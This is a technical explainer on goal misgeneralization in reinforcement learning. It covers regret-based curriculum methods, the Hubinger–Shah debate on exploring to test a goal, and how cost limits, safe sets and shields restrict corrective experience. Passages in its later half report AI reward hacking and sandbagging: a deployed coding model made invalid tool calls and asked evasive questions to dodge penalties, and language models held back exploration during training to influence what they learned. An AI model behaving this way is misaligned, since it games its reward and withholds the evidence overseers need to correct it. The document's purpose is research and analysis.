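The proof has two steps. First, the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret. Second, because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

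In the corridor, an adversary up against the policy "go to the end" would choose only levels with the coin in the side passage, where that policy's regret is 1. To reduce worst-case regret to 0.03, a policy has to collect the coin at least 97% of the time in every kind of level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix of levels must be an approximate minimax-regret policy. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within η of the worst, the guarantee loosens from ε to ε + η.

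The guarantee weakens more seriously when the agent cannot tell levels apart. Suppose some corridor levels hide the coin behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Guessing gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy can do better. A policy that enters side passages only half the time also has a regret of 0.5 in levels where the coin is in a side passage. This does not raise the worst-case regret, so the objective does not favor entering them more often. In deployment, the policy would lose a quarter of the coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would continue reducing regret in the remaining levels.

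The adversary needs to look for high regret rather than just low return, because some mazes have walls that completely cut off the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in these mazes, so every policy has zero regret. When the adversary's task was to minimise return, usually about 80% of its stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. The agents then failed even in levels where the goals did not conflict.

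Low regret is not the same as low harm, however. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a policy can fall short of the optimum and still do good, so distance from the optimum does not separate disappointing results from harmful ones. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what the designers would get if they deployed no agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a world whose state has nothing to do with their preferences. They call a performance V catastrophic to degree η if

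V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. Regret has no such reference point. In the corridor, a fall and a missed coin each leave the agent with one coin fewer, so they are equally bad when measured by regret.

### Finding the levels

The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels. Practical methods, known as unsupervised environment design, approximate this adversary with a program that chooses training levels as the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods.

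Prioritized level replay, or PLR, stores up to 4,096 levels. In some cycles it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution and runs the agent in them only to estimate the agent's regret. In other cycles it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high estimated regret, and then updates the estimates. Over time it keeps the levels with the highest regret. PLR can repeat a rare level many times, but only after drawing it from the training distribution.

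ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same and also edits the levels it has just used for training. It might add a wall or move the mouse's starting point, and it keeps an edited level if the agent's estimated regret there is high. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but once ACCEL had a distinguishing level, it could make many variants of it.

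Both methods need an estimate of regret. The agent's current return is easy to measure by running it, but the best achievable return is not. The researchers compared two estimators:

- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level.
- The oracle-latest estimator uses the true best return, which a separate program computes by solving the maze.

The difference between the max-latest and oracle-latest estimates of regret matters most for an agent with a proxy goal. Suppose the corridor agent has never reached the coin in a certain side passage. Its best return so far and its current return are both 0, so the max-latest estimate is 0 and there appears to be nothing left to learn in the level. The oracle-latest estimate is 1, because the best possible return is 1. A single lucky success would correct the max-latest estimate, but a shield that blocks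 the passage would prevent that success.

In most cases the adversaries greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the intended goal where ordinary training had failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator worked with α at 1%, and some worked at lower values. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust overall. ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Under the reported settings, a 200-million-step ACCEL run would draw about 1.6 million new levels, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing at the lowest α. ACCEL copied and edited these few levels to produce enough training to correct the goal.

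In a further experiment, edits could also move the cheese anywhere in the maze. ACCEL then prevented goal misgeneralization even when the ordinary training distribution contained no levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. This did not require specifying the proxy, but it did require making the cheese's position editable. If a level generator can only put a coin at the end of the corridor, the adversary cannot find a level that separates reaching the coin from reaching the end.

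In the two cheese environments, a run with either method took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the agent also has to play levels that it does not train on. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, they found that some trained agents succeeded with it in most positions but still failed in others.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys is nearly always worthwhile. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting keys it cannot use. In the original version by Langosco and colleagues, some agents tried to collect the keys displayed in their inventory.

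Here ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its best past return stays well below what it could achieve. The estimator therefore understated regret in the levels that contradicted the proxy, and the adversary did not favour them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's extra flexibility worsened the problem, since it could follow the biased estimates further than PLR could.

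The oracle-latest estimator avoided the failure, but it had to evaluate 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for a single level. This calculation is infeasible for harder tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, and that designers who already had this policy would not need to train the agent.

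*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels. Its replacement, maximised negative advantage, outperformed them, most clearly in larger environments when combined with a new way of generating levels. The work aimed to improve general performance. Levels that are hard for a capable agent may not be the ones where it pursues the wrong goal, so the result does not show whether the new estimate would have helped in Keys and Chests.

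*Dreaming in Code* adopts another recent approach, which favours levels with high learnability, meaning ones the agent solves sometimes but not always. This avoids estimating the best return. But an agent that always runs past the side passage never solves levels that require entering it, so those levels would score as low as ones it has mastered. Learnability may help while the agent still succeeds occasionally, but it would probably fail once the proxy has become a fixed habit.

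### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

Minimax regret can correct a proxy that nobody has identified, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent is allowed to train in levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, and that the reward in those levels is reliable.

If the drop in the corridor is real, training on distinguishing levels is dangerous. When the adversary plays only those levels, a coin-seeking agent's average rises from 3 falls per 10,000 levels to 100. Each trip is as risky as before, and the agent may need fewer levels in total, but a limit on falls per level would still block most of this training. The method selects the situations where the agent does worst, and some of them may be situations that a safety rule is meant to prevent.

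A reliable reward is also harder to guarantee in distinguishing levels. Designers usually check a reward in common situations, so errors are most likely in rare ones. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 corridor levels, a faulty sensor also gives reward for touching a lamp. This would hardly affect ordinary training. But a regret-seeking adversary would keep choosing those levels, because the agent is missing an available reward there, until the agent learned to touch lamps.

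In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the designers' reward correlates with the true one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. They then train the agent against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The assumption does not limit how bad the true reward can be in situations the reference policy never visits, so their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations it does visit. If the reference policy always runs to the end of the corridor, this method keeps the agent out of the side passages, whereas training for minimax regret leads it to enter them.

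A reward that made no mistakes in training can still be unreliable in this sense. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded by a fallible evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The two goals lead to different behaviour only where the evaluator would make a mistake, and there simulating the evaluator earns more reward than honesty. An adversary that found those situations and trained the agent on them would reinforce the wrong goal.

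## Exploring to become more competent and exploring to test the goal

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL look for levels that contradict a proxy goal. A capable agent might look for them itself, since exploring well means weighing what it would learn from an action against the action's downsides. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that an agent with a proxy goal could become very good at exploring and still never look for these levels, because what it would learn from them wouldn't help it pursue the goal it already has.

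### The maze with the green arrow

Hubinger imagines an agent that learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The designers then put it in a larger maze and move the arrow somewhere else. If the agent skilfully reaches the arrow and ignores the end, it has learned a proxy goal. When Hubinger first proposed the experiment, one reader admitted that he couldn't tell from the picture whether the designers wanted the arrow or the end. The agent has the same difficulty during training, because the arrow and the end are always in the same place.

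If this agent explores in order to reach the arrow, it will try unfamiliar turnings and learn where the dead ends are, which will make it better at reaching arrows. But it has no reason to visit both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which earns reward. Hubinger calls the first kind of exploration "capability exploration", because it improves the agent's ability to pursue the goal it has, and the second "objective exploration", because it gathers evidence about whether that goal is right. An agent that does only capability exploration becomes competent in more mazes, but its goal stays wrong.

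Hubinger connects this with corrigibility, the readiness of a system to let people correct it. An agent that doesn't mind having its goal changed will not resist correction, but it won't help with it either. To help, it would have to seek out information that shows people what is wrong with its goal, and he sees nothing in an ordinary learned goal that would lead the agent to do this.

The argument led Hubinger to an unusual reading of safe exploration research. Benchmarks such as Safety Gym reward an agent for reaching targets while it avoids traps. He sees much of this work as a constraint on capability exploration, since it limits what the agent may try while it gets better at its present goal. He thinks the work is valuable, but it leaves open how to bring about objective exploration and whether that would need its own constraint. In the corridor example, a rule that keeps the agent away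 from the drop limits both kinds of exploration in the same way, whether the agent came to practise its jumps or to find out what coins are worth.

### Who decides what the agent tries

Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, objected in the comments that Hubinger had treated two kinds of exploration as one. Across episodes, the training algorithm sends the agent to different parts of the environment to find out where the reward is. People design the rule for this, such as ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration or a novelty bonus, and the policy does not choose it. Within an episode, the policy itself can look around to find out which version of the environment it is in. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its training varied the health of a monster called Roshan, so it learned to go and check how strong Roshan was in the current game.

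The distinction matters because ordinary deep reinforcement learning maximises the return of a single episode. If an action lowers reward now and raises it only in a later episode, training gives the policy no credit for the later gain. Shah concluded that a policy trained this way would not start exploring across episodes on its own, whatever its goal.

Hubinger accepted the distinction and said he had mainly been thinking of online learning, in which an agent keeps learning while people use it and the boundary between episodes blurs. In a follow-up essay he proposed that safe exploration should mean improving exploration across episodes. Designers have to add this exploration deliberately, and it often lowers the reward in the episode where it happens. He argued that current safety research tries to reduce this loss. Hubinger also wanted experiments to find out which exploration techniques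 make an agent better at reaching its current goal and which improve the goal itself. The grid-world studies of exploration by Suau, Weltevrede and their colleagues measured performance, so they don't show which techniques improve the goal.

Shah and Hubinger continued to disagree about the damper. Shah pointed out that Safety Gym counts violations over the whole of training, and that its algorithms are meant to make the agent explore better. An agent that has crashed into a wall once should remember it and not crash again. Hubinger asked which goal "better" refers to. He also thought random exploration was fairly easy to make safe on average, provided that the policy is safe without the random actions and the environment is forgiving. Shah answered that by safe exploration researchers usually mean that no accident happens at all, and that a random action can still lead into a trap.

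Shah's objection defeats the strongest version of the argument for ordinary episodic training. The corridor agent does not choose its training data to protect its goal. If the algorithm's random actions take the agent to a coin in a side passage, it receives the intended reward, and the update makes those actions more likely even though the agent was "trying" to reach the end.

Episodic training tests an agent's goal only by luck or because a designer arranged it, for instance by choosing suitable levels. Random actions seldom take the agent far from the path it usually follows when pursuing the proxy goal, and a policy that has learned to search within an episode searches for whatever earned reward in training. For example, an agent that learned to search small mazes for the arrow will search a large maze for the arrow.

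Designers can also change what the policy gets credit for. When Shah made his objection, he called it "quite a weird thing to do" to plan across episodes, but researchers now train language models in a similar way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting point. After each failure the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and it could read this in the next attempt. An action in the first attempt received credit for

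G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in the first attempt and g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the second and third. An action that earns nothing but makes the second attempt succeed therefore gets 60% of the credit for that success. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. The trained model also tried a wider variety of moves.

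Jiang and colleagues did not test for proxy goals, but their scheme would show an agent in the corridor more episodes that contradict the proxy. A trial allows three attempts and ends as soon as one succeeds. In every 100 levels, an agent that always runs to the end would succeed on its first attempt in 97 and fail all three attempts in the other 3. The proxy would therefore be contradicted in 9 of 106 episodes, compared with 3 in 100 when the agent gets one attempt per level. After finding nothing at the end, the agent would also have a reason to look elsewhere on its next attempt. But if every training coin lay at the end, every trial would finish after one attempt and the agent would never learn to look anywhere else.

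### What a test of the goal is worth

Shah's second objection was that an agent uncertain about its objective would test it, for the same reason it would test anything else it was unsure of. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites earlier work in which neural networks trained on such games developed ways to seek information and answer questions. It also cites a classic theorem that, for a single decision-maker, the value of information is never negative. That value is the expected gain from acting on what a test would reveal, not counting any loss from the test itself, so a test is worth doing only if the gain exceeds the loss.

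Suppose that the corridor agent wants to do what its designers intend, and gives a probability p = 0.1 to the possibility that "go to the end" is the wrong goal. It expects to run 1,000 more episodes once it is deployed. If the goal is wrong, it will lose half a coin in each of them, because half of the coins will lie in side passages. A test that settles the question is then worth

0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 coins

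The test is to enter a side passage with a coin in it, while the drop is still open, and see whether the coin earns reward. This takes time worth 1 coin and carries a 1% chance of a fall. If a fall costs 1,000 coins, the expected cost of the test is 1 + 10 = 11 coins, and the test is well worth doing. At 10,000 coins per fall, the expected cost rises to 1 + 100 = 101 coins, and the test is not worth doing. It breaks even at 4,900 coins per fall, where its expected cost is 50 coins.

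The answer also depends on how much the agent doubts its goal:

| Probability that the proxy is wrong | Value of the test in coins | Worth it if a fall costs 1,000 coins? | Worth it if a fall costs 10,000 coins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 0.02 | 10 | No | No |
| 0 | 0 | No | No |

An agent that is certain of its proxy is in the bottom row. It never tests the goal, no matter how little effort the test would take or how long the agent will be in use.

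The number of future episodes matters just as much. With p = 0.1 and a fall that loses 10,000 coins, the test is worthwhile only if its result will guide more than 2,020 episodes. A single agent with 1,000 episodes ahead of it should not take the risk, but if three such agents share the result, one of them should. An agent that counts only the current episode would not run the test even if a fall lost only 1,000 coins. A trip into the side passage would then lose 11 coins on average and gain at most 1, so the agent would lose about 10 coins in that episode even if coins were the right goal. The 50 coins of benefit all come in later episodes.

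These figures assume that a single visit shows for certain whether the goal is wrong. A test that would expose a wrong goal only half the time is worth 25 coins, which is still more than its cost of 11. The test is worth less than it costs if it would expose a wrong goal less than 22% of the time.

One commenter on Hubinger's follow-up essay suggested treating all the episodes as one long problem in which the learner tries to keep its total regret low. If some outcomes are catastrophic enough to dominate the total, a low-regret learner has to be careful while it gathers information for later episodes. The corridor calculation is a small example of this, since it adds up falls and missed coins on one scale. That scale has to be the designers' own, because the end-seeking agent has no regret if regret is measured by how often it reaches the end.

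### Where the doubt would come from

The calculation assumes that the agent is uncertain about the right objective and cares what it is. An agent that only values reaching the end might be quite sure that its designers want coins, but a test would still be worth nothing to it, because learning more about their wishes doesn't help it reach the end. Shah's uncertain agent does care, because it aims to achieve whatever the right objective turns out to be.

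Hubinger agreed that an agent with the right uncertainty should act on it, but said that nobody knew how to train such an agent or verify that they had succeeded, and that it was unclear which probabilities the agent should give to the possible goals. Shah had already granted part of this, writing that an agent has no proper way to explore possible goals without a well-specified set of probabilities over them, just as it has no proper way to explore an environment without some expectation of what might be there.

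The agent's decision in the table depends heavily on those probabilities. If the true chance of a wrong goal is 0.1 but the agent puts it at 0.02, it values the test at 10 coins. The test costs 11, so the agent skips it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a similar weakness in the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person may want to turn a robot off. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance-game approach.) A robot that is uncertain about its objective provably lets the person turn it off, but the proof no longer holds if a faulty model leads the robot to compute the wrong probabilities.

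For narrower tasks, designers can build in uncertainty about the goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language-model assistant that receives ambiguous requests. The assistant keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is better than the expected result of acting at once.

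On a benchmark of household tasks, with a language model playing the user, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often calculated that it was better to act first. Similarly, testing the goal in the corridor is unnecessary if somebody will notice the first few missed coins and fix the goal.

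Here a language model both listed the possible intentions and estimated how well an action would serve each one. If an intention is missing from the list, it can't count as a reason to ask a question. The method therefore works where designers can get the model to list the relevant possibilities, which is harder with a proxy that nobody has thought of.

Greater intelligence may not be enough to correct a wrongly learned goal. Some people expect it to be, because an AI capable of doing science would see a coin away from the far end, notice that its past rewards fit both getting the coin and reaching the far end, and run an experiment to find out which goal is right. A capable agent could certainly design that experiment, but it might not want to run it. A result from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning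 effort went up, and they apparently used the extra reasoning to act on one reading of the request.

Shah's third point was that exploration is unnecessary if a person can supply the same information. A reliable answer to "is it the coin or the end?" is worth the same 50 coins as the test and carries no risk of a fall. The designers could let the agent ask a supervisor, or have people judge hypothetical behaviour before the agent tries it. Either way, somebody has to think of a question that distinguishes the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

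### Agents that learn while people use them

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, predicted that episode boundaries would eventually become obsolete, since humans learn well without them. Shah thought the question of whether training itself rewards a given piece of exploration would still remain. Hubinger agreed with Ray that the two kinds of exploration would merge, but this worried him. Without episode boundaries, an agent with a settled goal has a reason to explore to improve its own future performance, but only as far as doing so serves that goal.

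Learning during deployment also has a large advantage, because the agent meets situations that were rare in training. In the deployed corridor, half of the levels contradict the proxy and the fence has removed the danger. If the agent turns into side passages with a probability of 0.001, the average push towards doing so is 0.0005, which is still weak but about 17 times as strong as in training. How quickly the agent improves depends on how often it enters the side passages, which its own policy determines.

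A deployed learner can avoid the feedback that would correct it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on the reactions of real users, as often as every five hours. The developers at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

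Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. It would have made fewer and fewer edits if the developers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. The questions helped the model avoid the penalty whatever the user answered, though they could look like those of an agent that is unsure what the user wants. A high rate of questions is therefore poor evidence that a model is testing its goal.

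Jackson and colleagues dealt with flaws in a reward, and the model need not have had any long-term plan. Their account supports only one part of Hubinger's argument, that a deployed agent's own actions can remove the evidence that would correct it. The rest concerns an agent that plans ahead and has a fixed goal of its own. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that language models can hold back exploration during training and so influence what they learn.

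Designers who are unsure whether an agent has learned the right goal can test it even if the agent has no doubts. Once the fence is up, a trip into a side passage loses 1 coin and carries no risk. With 1,000 episodes to go, the trip is worthwhile if the designers put the chance of a wrong goal above 0.2%. The end-seeking agent's own goal would never give it a reason to make the trip, so the designers would have to send it.

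## What cost limits, safe sets and shields remove from experience

Whether designers can send an agent into a side passage depends on the safety method used in training. A cost limit caps the average harm, a safe set confines the agent to behaviour certified as safe using a model, and a shield blocks individual actions. Even at the same level of risk, these methods remove very different amounts of the experience that could correct a proxy goal.

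### Cost limits

Most researchers who study cost limits model the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step yields a cost as well as a reward and the expected cost must not exceed d. With J_r and J_c again standing for a policy's expected return and expected cost, the Lagrangian form of the problem turns the limit into an adjustable penalty λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

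Training changes the policy to increase this expression and changes λ to decrease it. So λ rises when the policy's cost is over the limit and falls, but never below zero, when the cost is under it.

In the corridor example, entering a side passage is worthwhile as long as λ is below 99, the same break-even point as for a fixed penalty. With a limit of 0.0001 falls per level, λ therefore rises to about 99 and the agent enters about a third of the side passages, so it gets corrective experience in about 1% of levels instead of 3%. This reduction could matter because ordinary training in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed contradicting levels to make up between about 1% and 10% of the total.

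The limit has no such effect on an agent that already runs to the end every time. The agent's cost is zero, so λ falls to zero and only habit keeps the agent out of the side passages. The limit starts to matter once the agent begins to enter them.

A single λ also sets the penalty for every kind of harm. Suppose the main corridor has a wet floor, and the agent slows down enough there only when λ reaches 200. A trip into a side passage is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so training discourages it, even though the penalty was raised because of the wet floor in the corridor.

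Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, enforces the limit at each update. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then uses the batch to predict how return and cost would change under slightly different policies. It picks the policy with the best predicted return among those that keep predicted cost within the limit and don't change the action probabilities too much in one step. If the current policy is already over the limit, CPO chooses the update only to reduce cost. These predictions all come from the current policy's behaviour, so if the batch contains no trips into a side passage, CPO predicts no gain from entering one and leaves the proxy unchanged.

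Sukhija and colleagues (2024) point out in *ActSafe* that CPO and similar deep-learning methods do not ensure safety during learning. This may even help correct a wrongly learned goal, because an agent that breaks the safety limit early in training gets experience that a stricter method would have prevented.

### Safe sets

Stricter methods start from behaviour that designers know to be safe and extend it step by step. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can return to its starting point with a probability of at least δ. Safety depends on the whole policy, because the same action in the same state can belong to one policy that returns the agent to its start and another that leaves it stuck. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so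 their algorithm enforces a somewhat stricter condition that it can check quickly.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 time steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. They measured how much each run reduced the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the rover's height map. The last column of the table applies the same safety levels to the corridor, with a single robot that nobody can replace after a fall. The robot is still intact after k trips into side passages with probability 0.99^k, and the column gives the largest k that keeps this probability above the safety level.

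| Safety level | Entropy reduction on Mars | Side passages a single robot may enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 35 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | No limit |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A safety constraint can therefore increase what an agent learns if an accident would permanently end its exploration. Among the constrained rovers, however, the most cautious learned about a fifth as much as the least cautious, and a safety level of 1.0 made exploration impossible. The corridor is more like this comparison among constrained rovers, because a fall there ends only the current episode.

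Other methods certify new territory from what the agent has measured nearby. In Wachi and Sui (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, every state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold h, and the agent knows neither these values nor the rewards in advance. It treats a state s as safe if some state s′ that it has already certified satisfies

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

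where l(s′) is a cautious lower estimate of the safety value at s′ and L is the fastest that safety can change with distance. If the lower estimate is 5, the threshold is 1 and safety can drop by at most 2 per metre, the agent may go up to 2 metres further. It must also be able to get there and back through certified states. The algorithm expands this region first and then looks for reward inside it.

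ActSafe applies a similar rule to whole policies. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ that is already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P is the highest expected cost that π′ could have under any model of the environment that fits the data so far, and D bounds the additional cost of the new policy. In the first phase, the agent ignores the task reward and runs whichever safe policy has the least predictable consequences. As it learns, the worst-case costs fall and more policies qualify as safe. The agent pursues the task reward only in the second phase.

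This kind of exploration could help with a wrongly learned goal because it does not depend on that goal. Suppose the fence is up but nobody has told the agent. An end-seeking agent in its first phase would still edge towards the side passage, because it can't yet predict what happens there, and would learn that the passage is safe. As and colleagues also compared ActSafe with an agent that pursued only the task reward, using three navigation tasks where that reward was rare. ActSafe did much better and broke the cost limit only once.

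ActSafe's guarantee is narrower. ActSafe proves that, with high probability, every episode respects the limit and the final policy performs within ε of the best one in the reachable safe set, which contains the policies that the agent could certify after a given number of expansions from where it started. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the reward function and is uncertain only about the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to its actions. In the corridor with an open drop and a limit of zero, no policy that enters a side passage ever joins the set. "Go to the end" is then the best policy in the set, so an agent that learns it fully satisfies the guarantee.

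*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data. Before each new action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over at once. In five training runs with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the car stayed within the limit throughout and ended up with about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy.

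SOOPER's cumulative regret also provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But this regret is measured against the best policy within the cost limit, so it doesn't count any extra reward that a policy could earn only by exceeding the limit.

Checking the limit at each decision is also stricter than checking it on average. A limit of 0.0003 falls per level on average lets the corridor agent enter every side passage with a coin, because the other 97 levels carry no risk. With the same limit, SOOPER would check the 1% risk facing an agent at the entrance. That risk is about 33 times the limit, so the cautious policy would take over every time.

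### What a shield blocks

Shields also check each decision. A classical shield allows an action only if the agent will still have a guaranteed way to avoid every bad state. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, such a shield guarantees safety and never interferes with a policy that was already perfectly safe. But it also blocks any action with even a tiny chance of disaster, which rules out most actions in many environments.

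*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that compares each action with the safest one available and blocks those that add too much risk. If no acceptable action remains, the shield picks the safest. In the arcade game Pac-Man and a service-robot task, agents with this shield needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. Avoiding early accidents can leave an agent more time for useful experience.

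Heck and colleagues write one version of the rule as a ratio. The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. In the corridor, the safest action is to run on, which has no risk. Entering the side passage has a 1% risk, so the shield blocks it for every positive δ, since 0.01δ is always greater than 0. A shield with a fixed threshold of 5% would let the agent in. Whether the agent ever sees the evidence against its proxy can therefore depend on how an engineer writes the safety rule.

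Better risk estimates can't remove the problem entirely either. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of disaster and allow every policy that respects the limit. In their example, the agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that leads to disaster, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield observes only a single run, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. To guarantee the limit, it has to forbid the bad action in at least one room, which rules out the acceptable policy of taking it only there.

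These proofs assume that the environment's dynamics are known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise guarantees safety throughout learning if the safety-relevant dynamics are known. Other recent shields learn some of this information. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) developed a shield that infers hidden properties such as friction or gravity while the agent acts, and adjusts to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024) assumes no prior knowledge of the dynamics. Its shield classifies new situations by their similarity to earlier safe and unsafe ones, and becomes more or less cautious depending on how safely the agent has behaved recently.

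A shield that learns from the agent's experience has a circular problem, however, since the shield also determines which experience the agent gets.

### A shield that learns the risks

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. It counts the transitions that occur as the agent explores, uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

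By default, the shield allows an action if it leaves the agent at least a 95% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any others within one percentage point of it. The default shield is robust, meaning it uses the worst probabilities in the range. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the designers allow 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

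The agent itself used ordinary Q-learning, with a random action 5% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. The final policies with the default shield performed as follows:

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a minimum vertical distance from a passing plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Get past a predator to reach a goal | 5.27 | 4.5% |
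| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a risky one that pays more | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 3.9% |

They compared these agents with an unshielded one, which only received a penalty for each accident, and with an "oracle" whose shield knew the true probabilities. In most environments, the agents with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as the oracle. The unshielded agent was generally less safe. In Crossroads it earned 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, and in Gravity it earned 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of them. The penalty for crashing did not outweigh the rewards the agent collected first.

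The oracle in Gravity earned 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. The adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half as much. Both faced the same danger, so the adaptive agent was missing reward that it could have collected safely.

Brorholt and colleagues trace the difficulty to the early shields. At the start there are no data, so the range of possible risks is wide for every action, and a robust shield classifies them all as unsafe. It cannot distinguish an action that has proved risky from an untried one. If it blocks an untried action, the agent collects no data on that action and the range stays wide, so even a safe action can remain blocked.

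Maps of where the agents went in the Antlion environment show that the two versions with a robust shield found the goal but kept to a few narrow paths. A third version, which used a single best guess for each probability instead of a range, hardly left the area around the start. The unshielded agent and the oracle wandered more freely around the routes they took.

Staying on familiar routes did not always make the agents safer either. In Aircraft, a robust shield sometimes kept the agent on a mediocre route because its risk was well known from frequent use. Other routes had wider ranges of possible risk, so they looked worse even where they might have been safer. An optimistic shield avoided this by letting the agent try anything that experience had not yet shown to be dangerous.

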